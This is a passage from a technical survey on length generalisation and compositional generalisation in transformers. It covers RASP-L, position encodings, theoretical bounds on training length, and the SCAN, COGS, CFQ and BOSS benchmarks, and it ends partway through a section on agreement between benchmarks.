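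A model could instead add up all the digits at once and check whether the total is odd. But attention computes averages, and in a string of 100 digits, the average rises only from 0.50 to 0.51 when the number of 1s goes from fifty to fifty-one. If the training strings had at most 40 digits, the training data would also contain no totals of 60. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the models did no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training.

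Counting avoids this problem because the model writes down each intermediate result. A scratchpad, where the model writes its intermediate steps, does the same for parity. The researchers put a letter before each digit, so that 00110 became "a0 b0 c1 d1 e0", and trained the model to answer "+ c − d +". A plus sign means the number of 1s so far is even, and a minus sign means it is odd. The 1 after "c" makes it odd, and the 1 after "d" makes it even again. Each output token requires only one step. On 50 digits, some of the models trained on up to 30 digits were perfect, as were all of those trained on up to 40.

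A scratchpad can also reduce accuracy. Transformers learned without a scratchpad to find the most frequent symbol in a sequence, and adding one that required them to sort the symbols made their final answers less accurate on longer sequences.

Some transformers fail to learn parity even at a fixed length. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained transformers on 65,536 examples of eight binary digits. Accuracy on the training examples was only 50% to 59%, although there are just 256 such strings to memorise. If a model fails this badly on its training data, testing it on longer strings cannot show how length affects its accuracy.

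### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed a general condition for length generalisation based on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. A RASP program can change each token separately, or gather information from earlier positions that meet some criterion, as attention does, but it cannot contain loops. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations they considered hard for a transformer to learn. For example, a RASP-L program can check which of two positions comes first or move to the next position, but it cannot calculate the midpoint of a sequence.

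They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer sequences if it has trained until it is nearly perfect on its training distribution and three conditions hold:

- Realisability: a single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- Simplicity: a short RASP-L program solves the task.
- Diversity: the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that gives wrong answers on longer sequences.

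Counting meets all three conditions if the training counts vary in length. If they all have the same length, the task fails the diversity condition. Parity without a scratchpad fails the simplicity condition because the natural program for it needs a loop.

| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Yes | Trained up to 50, nearly perfect at 100 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Trained up to 10, median accuracy of 50% at 60 |
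| Copy a sequence without repeated tokens | Yes | Trained up to 40, perfect at 50 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Trained up to 35 or more, strong at 50 |
| Copy a sequence of only two different tokens | None found | Fails |
| Add two numbers | None found | No better than chance |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance |

The two copying tasks differ in whether tokens repeat in the prompt. An induction head is enough to copy "a c d b", because each token occurs only once. In "a b a a b", "a" is followed by "b" in two places and by "a" in another, so the model has to keep track of its exact position in the sequence.

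Another experiment tested the preference for short programs directly. A transformer had to decide whether all 20 digits in a string were 1s. In training, any 0 was among the first 15 digits, so the last five were always 1s. The data fitted two rules, "look for a 0 anywhere" and "look for a 0 among the first 15". On test strings with a 0 only among the last five digits, the transformer answered correctly every time. Looking everywhere takes one line of RASP-L, while ignoring the last five digits would take a longer program. A rival theory, in which networks learn the simplest polynomial that fits the data, wrongly predicts that the transformer would ignore those digits.

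The conjecture is hard to test because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and there may be no practical way to find the shortest one. It also doesn't predict how far a model will generalise. Zhou and colleagues designed RASP-L with some idea of what is difficult for transformers, so it isn't surprising that it sorts familiar tasks correctly. Their better evidence is that when they changed a task's format to allow a shorter program, as with the parity scratchpad, the model generalised.

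### Unseen positions

A transformer needs a way to represent each token's position, called a position encoding. This can fail at new lengths even if the model has learned the right rule. In the simplest design, the model learns a separate list of numbers for each position. If no training sequence has more than 50 tokens, training never adjusts the numbers for position 51, so they keep their random starting values, much like the random embeddings of the new tokens that Kim and colleagues added to T5.

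Zhou and colleagues avoided this by filling the model's whole context with several unrelated problems and shifting them by a random amount. A short sum could then appear at position 3 or position 300, so every position got some training even though no problem exceeded the maximum length. They note that earlier experiments with artificial tasks typically did not do this, so untrained positions may explain some of their failures.

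Packing problems together doesn't teach a model to connect digits that are far apart within one problem. Index hints help with this by labelling each digit with a letter, so that 54 + 37 becomes "a5 b4 + a3 b7". The model can then match the 4 with the 7 by looking for the other "b", without working out the distance between them. With these hints, models generalised to longer sums of random numbers.

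Other position encodings represent the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions, and some transformers use none. Altabaa and colleagues compared nine encodings by training models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and testing them on inputs up to size 256. For each task they trained 135 models, using five random starting points for each encoding at each of three model sizes.

No single position encoding worked best for every task. One based on sine waves succeeded at looking up a numbered entry in a list. Encodings of the distance between tokens succeeded at the basic task of an induction head. Only a model without a position encoding succeeded at tracking brackets of one type nested to any depth.

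The lookup task needed another precaution because longer lists can require addresses that the model has never had to use. A model trained on lists of 32 entries, for example, has never had to look up entry 200, which a test on a 256-entry list could require. Altabaa and colleagues therefore limited the range of addresses in the length test.

A task counted as solved if at least one of the 135 models reached 90% at every test size, on a scale where 0% is chance for most tasks. For the brackets task, exactly one model did. This shows that a transformer can learn to handle longer strings of brackets, but training just one such model would probably produce one that fails. The standard is also generous because the best model is selected by its score on the long test items. A fairer estimate would choose the design on one set of long items and report its score on another.

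### Easy and hard cases in long samples

Models tend to score lower on long items even if they are equally reliable at every step. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would get 90% of ten-digit answers completely right but only 61% of fifty-digit answers. A fall to 61% would therefore not be evidence that the model is less reliable on longer sequences, but a fall to 0% would be.

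Random samples of long sequences also contain fewer easy cases. About 17% of random three-digit sums need no carrying, compared with about one in ten trillion random fifty-digit sums. A model that never carries would score 17% on the short sums and 0% on the long ones, although it makes the same mistake on both. To isolate the effect of length, a tester could compare three-digit and fifty-digit sums that each contain exactly one carry.

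Yet random long sums also contain few of the hardest cases, in which a carry has to travel across many places. An incoming carry makes a place carry in turn only if the two digits there add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. A model that decided whether to carry by looking only at the next three places to the right would get about 98% of random fifty-digit sums right, but it would fail whenever a carry had to travel much further.

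Zhou and colleagues therefore used two addition tests. The "easy carry" test used random numbers, and the "hard carry" test used sums with the longest possible chain of carries, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. With index hints, models generalised to longer easy sums whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. On hard sums of 50 digits, most models that wrote the answer backwards made no errors once their training included sums of more than 40 digits, while those that wrote it forwards did not generalise at all.

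Writing a sum backwards, from the last digit to the first, is easier because the model can compute each carry from the previous digit, as in written arithmetic. To write the first digit first, it has to compute every carry in advance. A RASP-L program for this order exists but is much longer.

They then changed the training data. For each sum, they picked the length of the carry chain at random, from zero up to the number of digits, and then chose random numbers with a chain of that length. This balanced sampling produced many more long chains, and models that wrote the answer forwards now generalised to the hard sums as well. The earlier failure was therefore due at least partly to the training data.

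A test with only the hardest sums, in which a carry passes through every place, would have its own shortcut. The answer is always a 1 followed by zeros, except perhaps for the last digit, so a model could learn to recognise these sums without learning to add. Testing carry chains of every length would avoid this.

Length can also make a task easier. Suppose the task is to determine whether a random string contains every letter of a 15-letter alphabet. The answer is "yes" for about three in a million strings of 15 letters, 60% of strings of 50 letters, and nearly all strings of 250 letters. A model that always answers "yes" would be almost perfect on the longest strings. Test designers can prevent this by constructing long strings that lack a letter, so that both answers are equally common.

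### How long the training sequences must be

Theorists have tried to determine which tasks allow length generalisation and how long the training sequences must be. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) proved part of Zhou and colleagues' conjecture. The proof uses C-RASP, a related language whose programs can count how many earlier tokens meet a condition. If a C-RASP program can express the task, an idealised learner generalises to every length once it has trained on sequences up to some finite length. This learner always finds the simplest transformer that fits all the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training would succeed. It also doesn't specify the training length required.

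C-RASP's predictions matched the experiments by Altabaa and colleagues on 13 of the 16 tasks in the length test, the best result of the seven theories examined. Transformers failed on ten of these tasks, so predicting failure every time would have been right for ten. One of C-RASP's wrong predictions was for the basic induction task. The task counts as hard under C-RASP because C-RASP programs cannot select positions based on the current token, but models of 5 of the 27 designs solved it at every length.

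Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated a sufficient length, $N$, for simplified transformers. For models with one layer, it is at most of the order of the larger of these two terms:

$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V^6\,\Delta^7\,(L\tau)^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score and a lower one, and $L$ depends on the size of the model's weights. The position encoding repeats after $\Delta$ positions, and a further positional effect reaches back $\tau$ positions. $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. If two such models, for example the trained model and one that follows the correct rule, agree to within $\varepsilon$ on every input of up to $N$ tokens, their outputs differ by at most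 a constant times $\varepsilon$ on inputs of any length.

The proof shows that for each long input, some short input has nearly the same effect on both models. For example, a model that only averages over tokens gives the same output for a string with 300 As and 700 Bs as for one with 3 As and 7 Bs. If the models agree on the short string, they must nearly agree on the long one.

The formula is more useful for showing how the sufficient training length changes with vocabulary size than for calculating that length. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the second term by 64, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens contributes a factor of about 10<sup>28</sup>. No training set could contain sequences that long. However, the formula gives a length that is always enough, and real models may need far shorter sequences.

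Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can take the maximum size of a C-RASP program with two or more levels of counting and return a training length that is always sufficient for generalising to longer strings. The same is true for the matching class of transformers. Both results hold even if the learner receives every possible string up to that length and makes no mistakes on them.

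Their proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, and shows how to write a program that accepts a string only if the numbers of its different letters solve a given equation. For example, the smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y at least 1 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A program that checks this equation therefore rejects every string of fewer than about 2 billion letters, and no shorter training string can distinguish it from a program that rejects everything. Other equations have far larger solutions, and no algorithm can determine for every equation whether it has a solution.

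This result concerns the worst case, and nobody needs a language model to recognise such strings. Yang and colleagues found that a computable length is sufficient for transformers that round all their internal numbers to a fixed precision, as real computers do. That length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs require strings that long.

### A few long strings or many short ones

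The number of training strings matters as well as their length. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, derived a bound that includes both. For transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding, trained on $N$ random strings of up to $K$ letters, the error on longer random strings is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B}{N \cdot a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = \Pr\left[\text{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\right].$$

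Here $B$ depends on the size of the models, $s$ is the number of letters in the alphabet, and $C$ is the maximum number of stages a string can pass through before the comparison between the trained and correct models settles. Each new letter moves the string to the next stage with probability at least $1/s$. The quantity $a(K)$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ tries, which is a lower bound on the probability that the comparison has settled after $K$ letters.

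Suppose $s$ is 2 and $C$ is 10. With fewer than 10 letters there is no guarantee, however many strings the model trains on. With 10 letters, $a(K)$ is 1/1024, because every letter has to lead to the next stage. With 20 letters, $a(K)$ rises to 0.59, so the same guarantee needs about 600 times fewer strings and 300 times fewer letters in total. Doubling the length again, to 40, reduces the number of strings by a factor of only 1.7, so the total number of letters increases.

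Henry and colleagues tested this on models trained in the ordinary way, using test strings five times as long as those in training. The tasks included detecting whether a string contained every letter of an alphabet and whether it alternated often enough between blocks of As and Bs. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of strings the models needed, as the theory predicts. When they varied the number of strings, they also adjusted the string length for each task so that a similar share of the strings contained the required letters or blocks. Otherwise, one task might have seemed to need more data only because fewer of its strings were informative.

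The guarantee applies to random strings, and most long random strings have settled. A model could satisfy the guarantee and still fail on a rare 250-letter string that lacks one letter of the alphabet. The bound's constants are also too large to give realistic numbers.

According to Yang and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues (2021) found that models with between 50 million and 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15 digits. Training on 30 digits allowed some generalisation to 60, but more data beyond a certain point made little difference.

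### Twice the training length

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compares transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a single internal state. The task is to add a series of numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number *m* (when *m* = 2, this is parity). All remainders are equally likely at every length, so the answer doesn't become easier to guess as sequences get longer.

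Each model was trained to give only the final answer, all the running totals after the whole series, or each running total as soon as it received the next number. The experiments also varied *m*, the maximum length (5 to 30 numbers) and the mix of lengths in training.

On series twice as long as the longest in training, the transformers scored close to chance in every setting. The recurrent networks were perfect or nearly perfect in most settings where they gave each total immediately. They failed when they had to give the totals after the whole series, because a single state has little room for all the numbers.

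Many of the transformers' failures are little evidence about the effect of length, because the models had not learned the task at the training lengths either. When trained only on final answers, they learned parity for series of up to 10 numbers, but not up to 20 or 30. The cases they did learn are more informative. A transformer that wrote the totals after the series needed only about 1,700 examples to learn remainders after division by 5 for lengths of up to 20, but its accuracy was close to chance at length 40.

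Even this result could have two causes. The transformers followed the design of GPT-2, which learns a separate embedding for each position. The embeddings for the later test positions were therefore untrained, unless the training problems were shifted along the context, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Zhou and colleagues' parity models also had letters to mark their place, and their successful test extended the length from 40 to 50 rather than doubling it.

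Ebrahimi and colleagues have better evidence from a comparison without any unseen lengths. They measured how many examples a model needed to learn one length at a time, and how many it needed to learn all lengths from 2 to 10 together. The sharing factor is the sum of the separate numbers divided by the joint number:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

A model that learns one rule for all lengths should have a factor well above 1, because examples of one length help with the others. The recurrent networks had such a factor, except when they had to give the totals at the end. For transformers in that format, the factor was 0.28, so a single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine separate models combined. This suggests that the transformers learned a different solution for each length, which would also explain why they had no solution for longer series.

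### Longer training

Training a model for longer can make it worse at long sequences. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, trained transformers with 400 million parameters on text sequences of about 2,000 tokens. During training, they tested the models on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens from RULER, a set of tasks that require finding information in long texts. Under the usual training method, the models did best after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then got worse.

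The usual method includes weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. Without it, the best score was 55% higher and came after 44,000 steps, but the score had fallen by almost half by the end of training. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal values during training, greatly reduced this decline when the researchers applied it at the right point in each layer.

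They also tried dropout on SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. They restricted some of its layers to the most recent 4,000 tokens and continued training with sequences of that length. The model could then find a single planted piece of information in texts 64 times as long. This tests positions more than patterns, because only the text around the planted information gets longer.

Vasylenko and colleagues conclude that models can overfit to the length of their training sequences. Someone who tests only the final model could therefore blame the network's design for a failure that an earlier version of the model would not have shown.

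### Length and having learned the rule

A language model can fail at a new length even if it has learned the rule, just as an eight-digit pocket calculator adds correctly but fails on nine-digit sums. For example, some positions may be untrained, or small errors may add up. One way to check is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. If a model succeeds after its designers train all the positions, its earlier failure was not good evidence that it hadn't learned the rule.

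However, the remedy must not do part of the task. Index hints mark which digits belong together, so a model's success with them is evidence that it has learned to carry, but not that it can line up two long numbers by itself.

The kind of mistake a model makes is also evidence of what it learned. A model that gets one digit in a hundred wrong at every length is probably applying a general method unreliably. The DataAlchemy models, trained only on four-letter strings, tended to give four-letter answers to longer questions, so they had learned the length as part of the task.

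Success at a new length rules out methods that work only at the training lengths, but it doesn't rule out a model that checks only three places to the right before it carries. Ruling that out requires sums in which carries travel further, and a model that passed those might still fail at a distance nobody tested. Such a failure becomes less plausible as the gap between training and test lengths grows. If a model adds correctly at eight times its training length, with both short and long carries, its success would be hard to explain without something very close to the ordinary rule of addition, because its training could not have taught it a separate method for those lengths.

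## Test sets with new combinations or from another source

A test of new combinations keeps everything familiar except how the parts fit together. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the condition formally. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of primitives in a data set, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rules for combining them and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of combinations that occur, then

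$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{test}} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{C}_{\text{test}} = \emptyset.$$

The first two conditions are meant to make the test fair, and the third makes it new. The tester still has to decide what counts as a combination, and this choice varies a great deal between benchmarks.

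### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built SCAN from 20,910 commands in an artificial language of 13 words. The model has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The words "and" and "after" join two commands. Lake and Baroni tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, all without pretraining.

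When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the held-back ones right, and training on only 4% of the commands was enough to get about 93% right. The held-back commands were new combinations of familiar parts. For example, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was missing from the training set, but its parts occurred there dozens of times in other commands. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) suggests that this split may test only what Robert Hadley called weak systematicity, the ability to handle new sentences in which every word keeps a position it had in training.

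The "jump" split is stricter. The training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, alongside the full range of commands for the other verbs, such as "walk twice". The test set consists of longer commands with "jump". Someone who understands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", but the best network got only 1.2% of the test commands right. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3%.

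Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training outputs. The action LTURN occurred in the output for "walk left" and many other training commands, so the networks were trained to produce it within longer sequences, whereas JUMP occurred only as the complete output of a one-word command.

Even the "turn left" networks had probably not learned the intended rule. In one typical run, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", and it is hard to imagine a person making that mistake.

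Lake and Baroni admit that the "jump" split may give a network too little evidence that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". A rule that produces JUMP only in reply to the single word "jump" fits every training example. So they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38% with 8 such commands, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. Eight examples should have been plenty for a learner that had the rules for "twice" and "and", so lack of evidence about one word can't be the whole problem. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation.

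### New roles for words and new places for phrases

COGS, a benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, has 21 kinds of test case with 1,000 sentences each. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) classifies 18 of them as lexical and 3 as structural. In a lexical case, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it did not occur in training, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the training sentences use it only as a subject. In a structural case, the structure is new. One structural case attaches prepositional phrases to subjects ("The cake on the table burned"), while the training sentences attach them only to objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). The other two nest clauses or prepositional phrases 3 to 12 levels deep, while the training sentences nest them at most 2 levels deep.

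*COGS* originally tested small transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) that had not been pretrained. The models scored 96% to 99% on a random test set and 16% to 35% on the new combinations. Accuracy on the structural cases was zero or nearly zero, so nearly all the correct answers were on lexical cases.

The failures on deep nesting are partly due to output length. In 90% of them, the model ended its output too early. The transformer also got only 13% of ordinary test sentences right when they required outputs of more than 95 tokens, so its near-zero score on deeper nesting is weak evidence of a problem with nesting itself. The LSTM provides stronger evidence, because it got 68% of the long ordinary outputs right but only 2% of the sentences with deeper prepositional phrases.

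Only 3 of the 21 cases in COGS are structural, so a model that got all of them wrong and every lexical case right would still score 86% overall. SLOG, a later extension, adds 17 structural cases, including relative clauses and questions.

### Whether the structural cases are fair

Researchers disagree about whether a model could be expected to solve the structural cases from the training data. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, describe a standard that Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019. Under this standard, a test is fair if the training set shows a simple lookup-table learner every operation with every kind of argument that the operation will receive in the test. A new simple noun phrase is a fair subject because its formula has the same shape as those of the subjects in training, but "the cake on the table" is not,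 because its formula has a different shape. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts go further and call this case ill-posed.

Moisio and colleagues think the standard is too strict, and reply that the evidence shows only that the structural cases are harder. But two rules fit the training sentences. Either any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase, or only objects can. (DataAlchemy created a similar ambiguity by withholding F2 F2.) *COGS* argues that children adopt the first rule although they probably don't hear modifiers in every position. A model that learns the second rule lacks this human preference, but its rule is still consistent with the training data.

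Moisio and colleagues propose a different explanation for the gap between lexical and structural cases. They define type diversity as the number of different structures that phrases of a given type have in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" have the same structure, a determiner followed by a noun, while "a cat on a mat" has a second. COGS has many words but few structures, so a model gets far more evidence that words are interchangeable than that structures are.

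To test this, they added ordinary variety such as adjectives, plurals and verb tenses to COGS, and generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN. New ways of building noun phrases helped models handle prepositional phrases in subjects. In the SCAN variants, accuracy rose with type diversity by about the same amount for lexical and structural cases. These results are good evidence against the view that transformers are inherently bad at structural generalisation. Earlier researchers had based that view mostly on COGS and its variants.

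### Compound divergence

SCAN and COGS withhold combinations that their designers picked by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure how new the combinations in any split are. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. An ideal split has nearly the same distribution of atoms in the training and test sets but very different distributions of compounds.

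To compare two distributions, they use a measure known as the Chernoff coefficient. If atom or compound $k$ has a share of $a_k$ in the training set and $b_k$ in the test set, the coefficient is

$$C_\alpha = \sum_k a_k^{\alpha}\, b_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 if they have nothing in common. Atom divergence and compound divergence are then

$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds}).$$

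Because $\alpha$ is smaller for compounds, the sum depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training, and much less on how often. For example, a compound that makes up 1% of the training set and 50% of the test set adds 0.34 to the sum when $\alpha$ is 0.1, but only 0.07 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

Keysers and colleagues illustrate the idea with four questions:

1. Who directed Inception?
2. Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?
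3. Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?
4. Who produced Inception?

The seven atoms are two question patterns ("Who…" and "Did…"), two verbs and three names. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a compound be any pair of atoms in the same question. Questions 1 and 4 then have three compounds each, and questions 2 and 3 have six each.

Suppose the model trains on questions 1 and 2, and the test consists of questions 3 and 4. Each atom occurs once on each side, with a share of 1/7, so $C_{0.5} = 7 \times 1/7 = 1$ and the atom divergence is 0. Each side has nine compounds, with a share of 1/9 each. Four occur on both sides: "Did" with Nolan, "Did" with Goldfinger, Nolan with Goldfinger, and "Who" with Inception. Therefore

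$$C_{0.1} = 4 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{0.1}\left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^{0.9} = \tfrac{4}{9}, \qquad D_C = \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

There are two other ways to divide the questions into pairs:

| Training questions | Test questions | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 and 3 (both "direct") | 2 and 4 (both "produce") | 0.29 | 0.56 |
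| 1 and 4 (both "Who") | 2 and 3 (both "Did") | 0.71 | 1 |

The last split has the highest compound divergence, but only because the "Did" pattern, Nolan and Goldfinger are missing from training. A failure on it would show nothing about whether a model can combine familiar parts. This is why Keysers and colleagues maximise compound divergence only among splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

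They applied the method to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a program generated from 443 rules. The model has to translate each question into a query for Freebase, a large database of facts. The atoms are the rules, and the compounds are groups of two or more rules that the program applied together. A weighting prevents a compound from counting twice when it nearly always occurs inside a particular larger one. A search procedure adds questions to the training or test set one at a time, keeping the atom and compound divergences as close as possible to their targets. The resulting maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits of CFQ have a compound divergence of about 0.7.

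An LSTM and two kinds of transformer scored over 97% on a random split of CFQ and 15% to 19% on the MCD splits. On SCAN, their scores fell from almost 100% to between 1% and 6%. Across CFQ splits that varied in compound divergence, that divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while the difference in length between training and test items accounted for 11% to 22%.

*COGS* objects that an MCD split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. After a failure on the "jump" split, a researcher knows which combination was missing, but an MCD split changes thousands of combinations, some slightly and others completely. In CFQ's MCD splits, the training outputs were also 16% to 27% shorter on average than the test outputs.

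Moisio and colleagues think their results contradict the idea that compound divergence explains difficulty. Adding more kinds of phrase to the training data can increase compound divergence by making the training data less like the test data, but in their experiments greater diversity raised accuracy. The strong correlation in CFQ may therefore hold only among splits of the same collection, where the variety of the data stays roughly constant.

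*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapted the method to questions written by people. The wording of these questions doesn't come from known rules, so the paper takes the atoms and compounds from the formal output instead. For a geography question, "longest" and "river" could be atoms and "longest(river)" a compound.

### Later results

Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both small models by 2026 standards. They trained some versions only on correct outputs, and trained others on correct outputs first and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct or partly correct answers.

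| Test | Best original result | Range for Fu and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, outputs longer than in training | 21% | 12–23% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90% | 69–79% |
| COGS, all new combinations | 35% | 81–84% |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 19% | 79–84% |

Pretraining probably helps with COGS and CFQ because they use English sentences, including many combinations that were already in the models' web training data. It seems to help much less with SCAN. On its longer outputs, models with billions of parameters did about as well as Lake and Baroni's best network, which had one hidden layer of 50 units. Reinforcement learning raised every score, usually by only a few points. The COGS scores are all below the 86% that a model could reach without solving any structural case, so they don't show whether the models had learned to handle new structures.

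Other methods have reached almost 100% accuracy on SCAN. According to *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), least-to-most prompting, which has a model break a problem into simpler ones and solve them in order, reached 99.7%. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for MIRAGE, a system trained on randomly generated grammars and given a specification of SCAN's grammar. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many near-perfect results on such benchmarks require additional training data or special network designs that nobody has shown to work at larger scale.

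Lake and Baroni asked whether a network could infer the rules of SCAN from examples. MIRAGE receives the rules and has to apply them. That is also worth testing, but MIRAGE's score doesn't show that it could have inferred the rules from examples.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A tester can withhold combinations only from data that can be broken into parts, and ordinary text rarely comes with a list of its parts. A common alternative is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another for the same task. Arora and colleagues, for example, trained on film reviews and tested on Yelp reviews. The shift is realistic, but the tester doesn't control what changes between the datasets.

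Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, complain that researchers often choose such datasets because they are popular. Many pairs turn out to be very similar, or the model does almost as well on the second as on the first. Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks: sentiment analysis, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names in text, and answering questions about a passage. Each task has one training dataset and three shifted test sets, which they selected in three steps:

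1. Choose a large and varied dataset for training.
2. Look for test sets from different sources, with at most one per source and low similarity in meaning to the training data.
3. Train a model on the training dataset, and give priority to the test sets on which its accuracy falls most.

For the second step, they used SimCSE, a model that represents each text as a list of numbers. They averaged these lists over each dataset and measured the similarity of the averages, with 100 for identical ones. For sentiment analysis, they chose Amazon product reviews as the training dataset and fine-tuned T5-large on it. The model scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews and had these results on the other candidates:

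| Candidate | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Product reviews | 86 | 130 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | Sentences meant to be difficult for models | 57 | 14 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 49 | 132 | 89.3% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 37 | 229 | 92.7% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 34 | 19 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 25 | 20 | 49.9% |

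Yuan and colleagues selected DynaSent, SST and SemEval as test sets. DynaSent is closer in meaning to the Amazon reviews than Yelp or IMDb is, yet accuracy on it was the lowest, so similarity in meaning predicted the size of the drop poorly. Text length predicted it better, since the three datasets with low accuracy are the three with short texts. A long review contains several clues to the writer's opinion, so a model can miss one and still find another.

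The comparison also mixes two versions of the task. DSC and IMDb contain only positive and negative reviews, while the other datasets also contain neutral examples, which are probably harder to classify. This may explain some of the gap between IMDb and SST, which both consist of opinions about films. There could also be a label shift. If "neutral" means a lukewarm review in one dataset and a tweet without any opinion in another, a model that classifies every Amazon review correctly would still mislabel some of the tweets.

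A useful control would be a second model trained on DynaSent's own training set. If it scored 90% on the DynaSent test, most of the first model's drop would be due to the difference between the datasets, whereas a score of 55% would suggest that the sentences are hard even for a model trained on DynaSent.

### Choosing test sets by the drop in performance

In the third step of the protocol, Yuan and colleagues chose test sets with large performance drops, so the large drops on BOSS can't show that models usually do much worse on a new source. T5-large averaged 57.5% on the three sentiment datasets they selected and 92.5% on the other three.

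Difficult test sets are still preferable for comparing models, because a test can hardly distinguish between models that all score above 90%. Selecting for difficulty is harmless for this purpose as long as it doesn't favour some models over others.

BOSS does not fully meet this condition. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better on the original datasets, while large language models given a few examples in the prompt did better on the shifted ones. However, they had chosen the shifted datasets partly because a fine-tuned model failed on them. This made them less likely to select datasets on which fine-tuned models succeeded and large language models failed. The finding may be correct, but this comparison is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

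The same bias makes another of their results more convincing. They tried five methods designed to make models more robust, and none significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning. The selection was based on where ordinary fine-tuning failed, so the other methods should have had a slight advantage.

A tester could reduce the problem by using one group of models to select test sets and reporting results for a different group. The tester could also report scores on the rejected test sets, as Yuan and colleagues do for sentiment analysis.

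### Agreement between benchmarks

If compositional generalisation were a single ability, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. Sun and colleagues checked this by testing six models on 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. In Spider, models translate questions written by people into database queries. The models were T5, BART, a transformer without pretraining, two LSTMs and Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks.

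They measured agreement with Kendall's τ. For a ranking of $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

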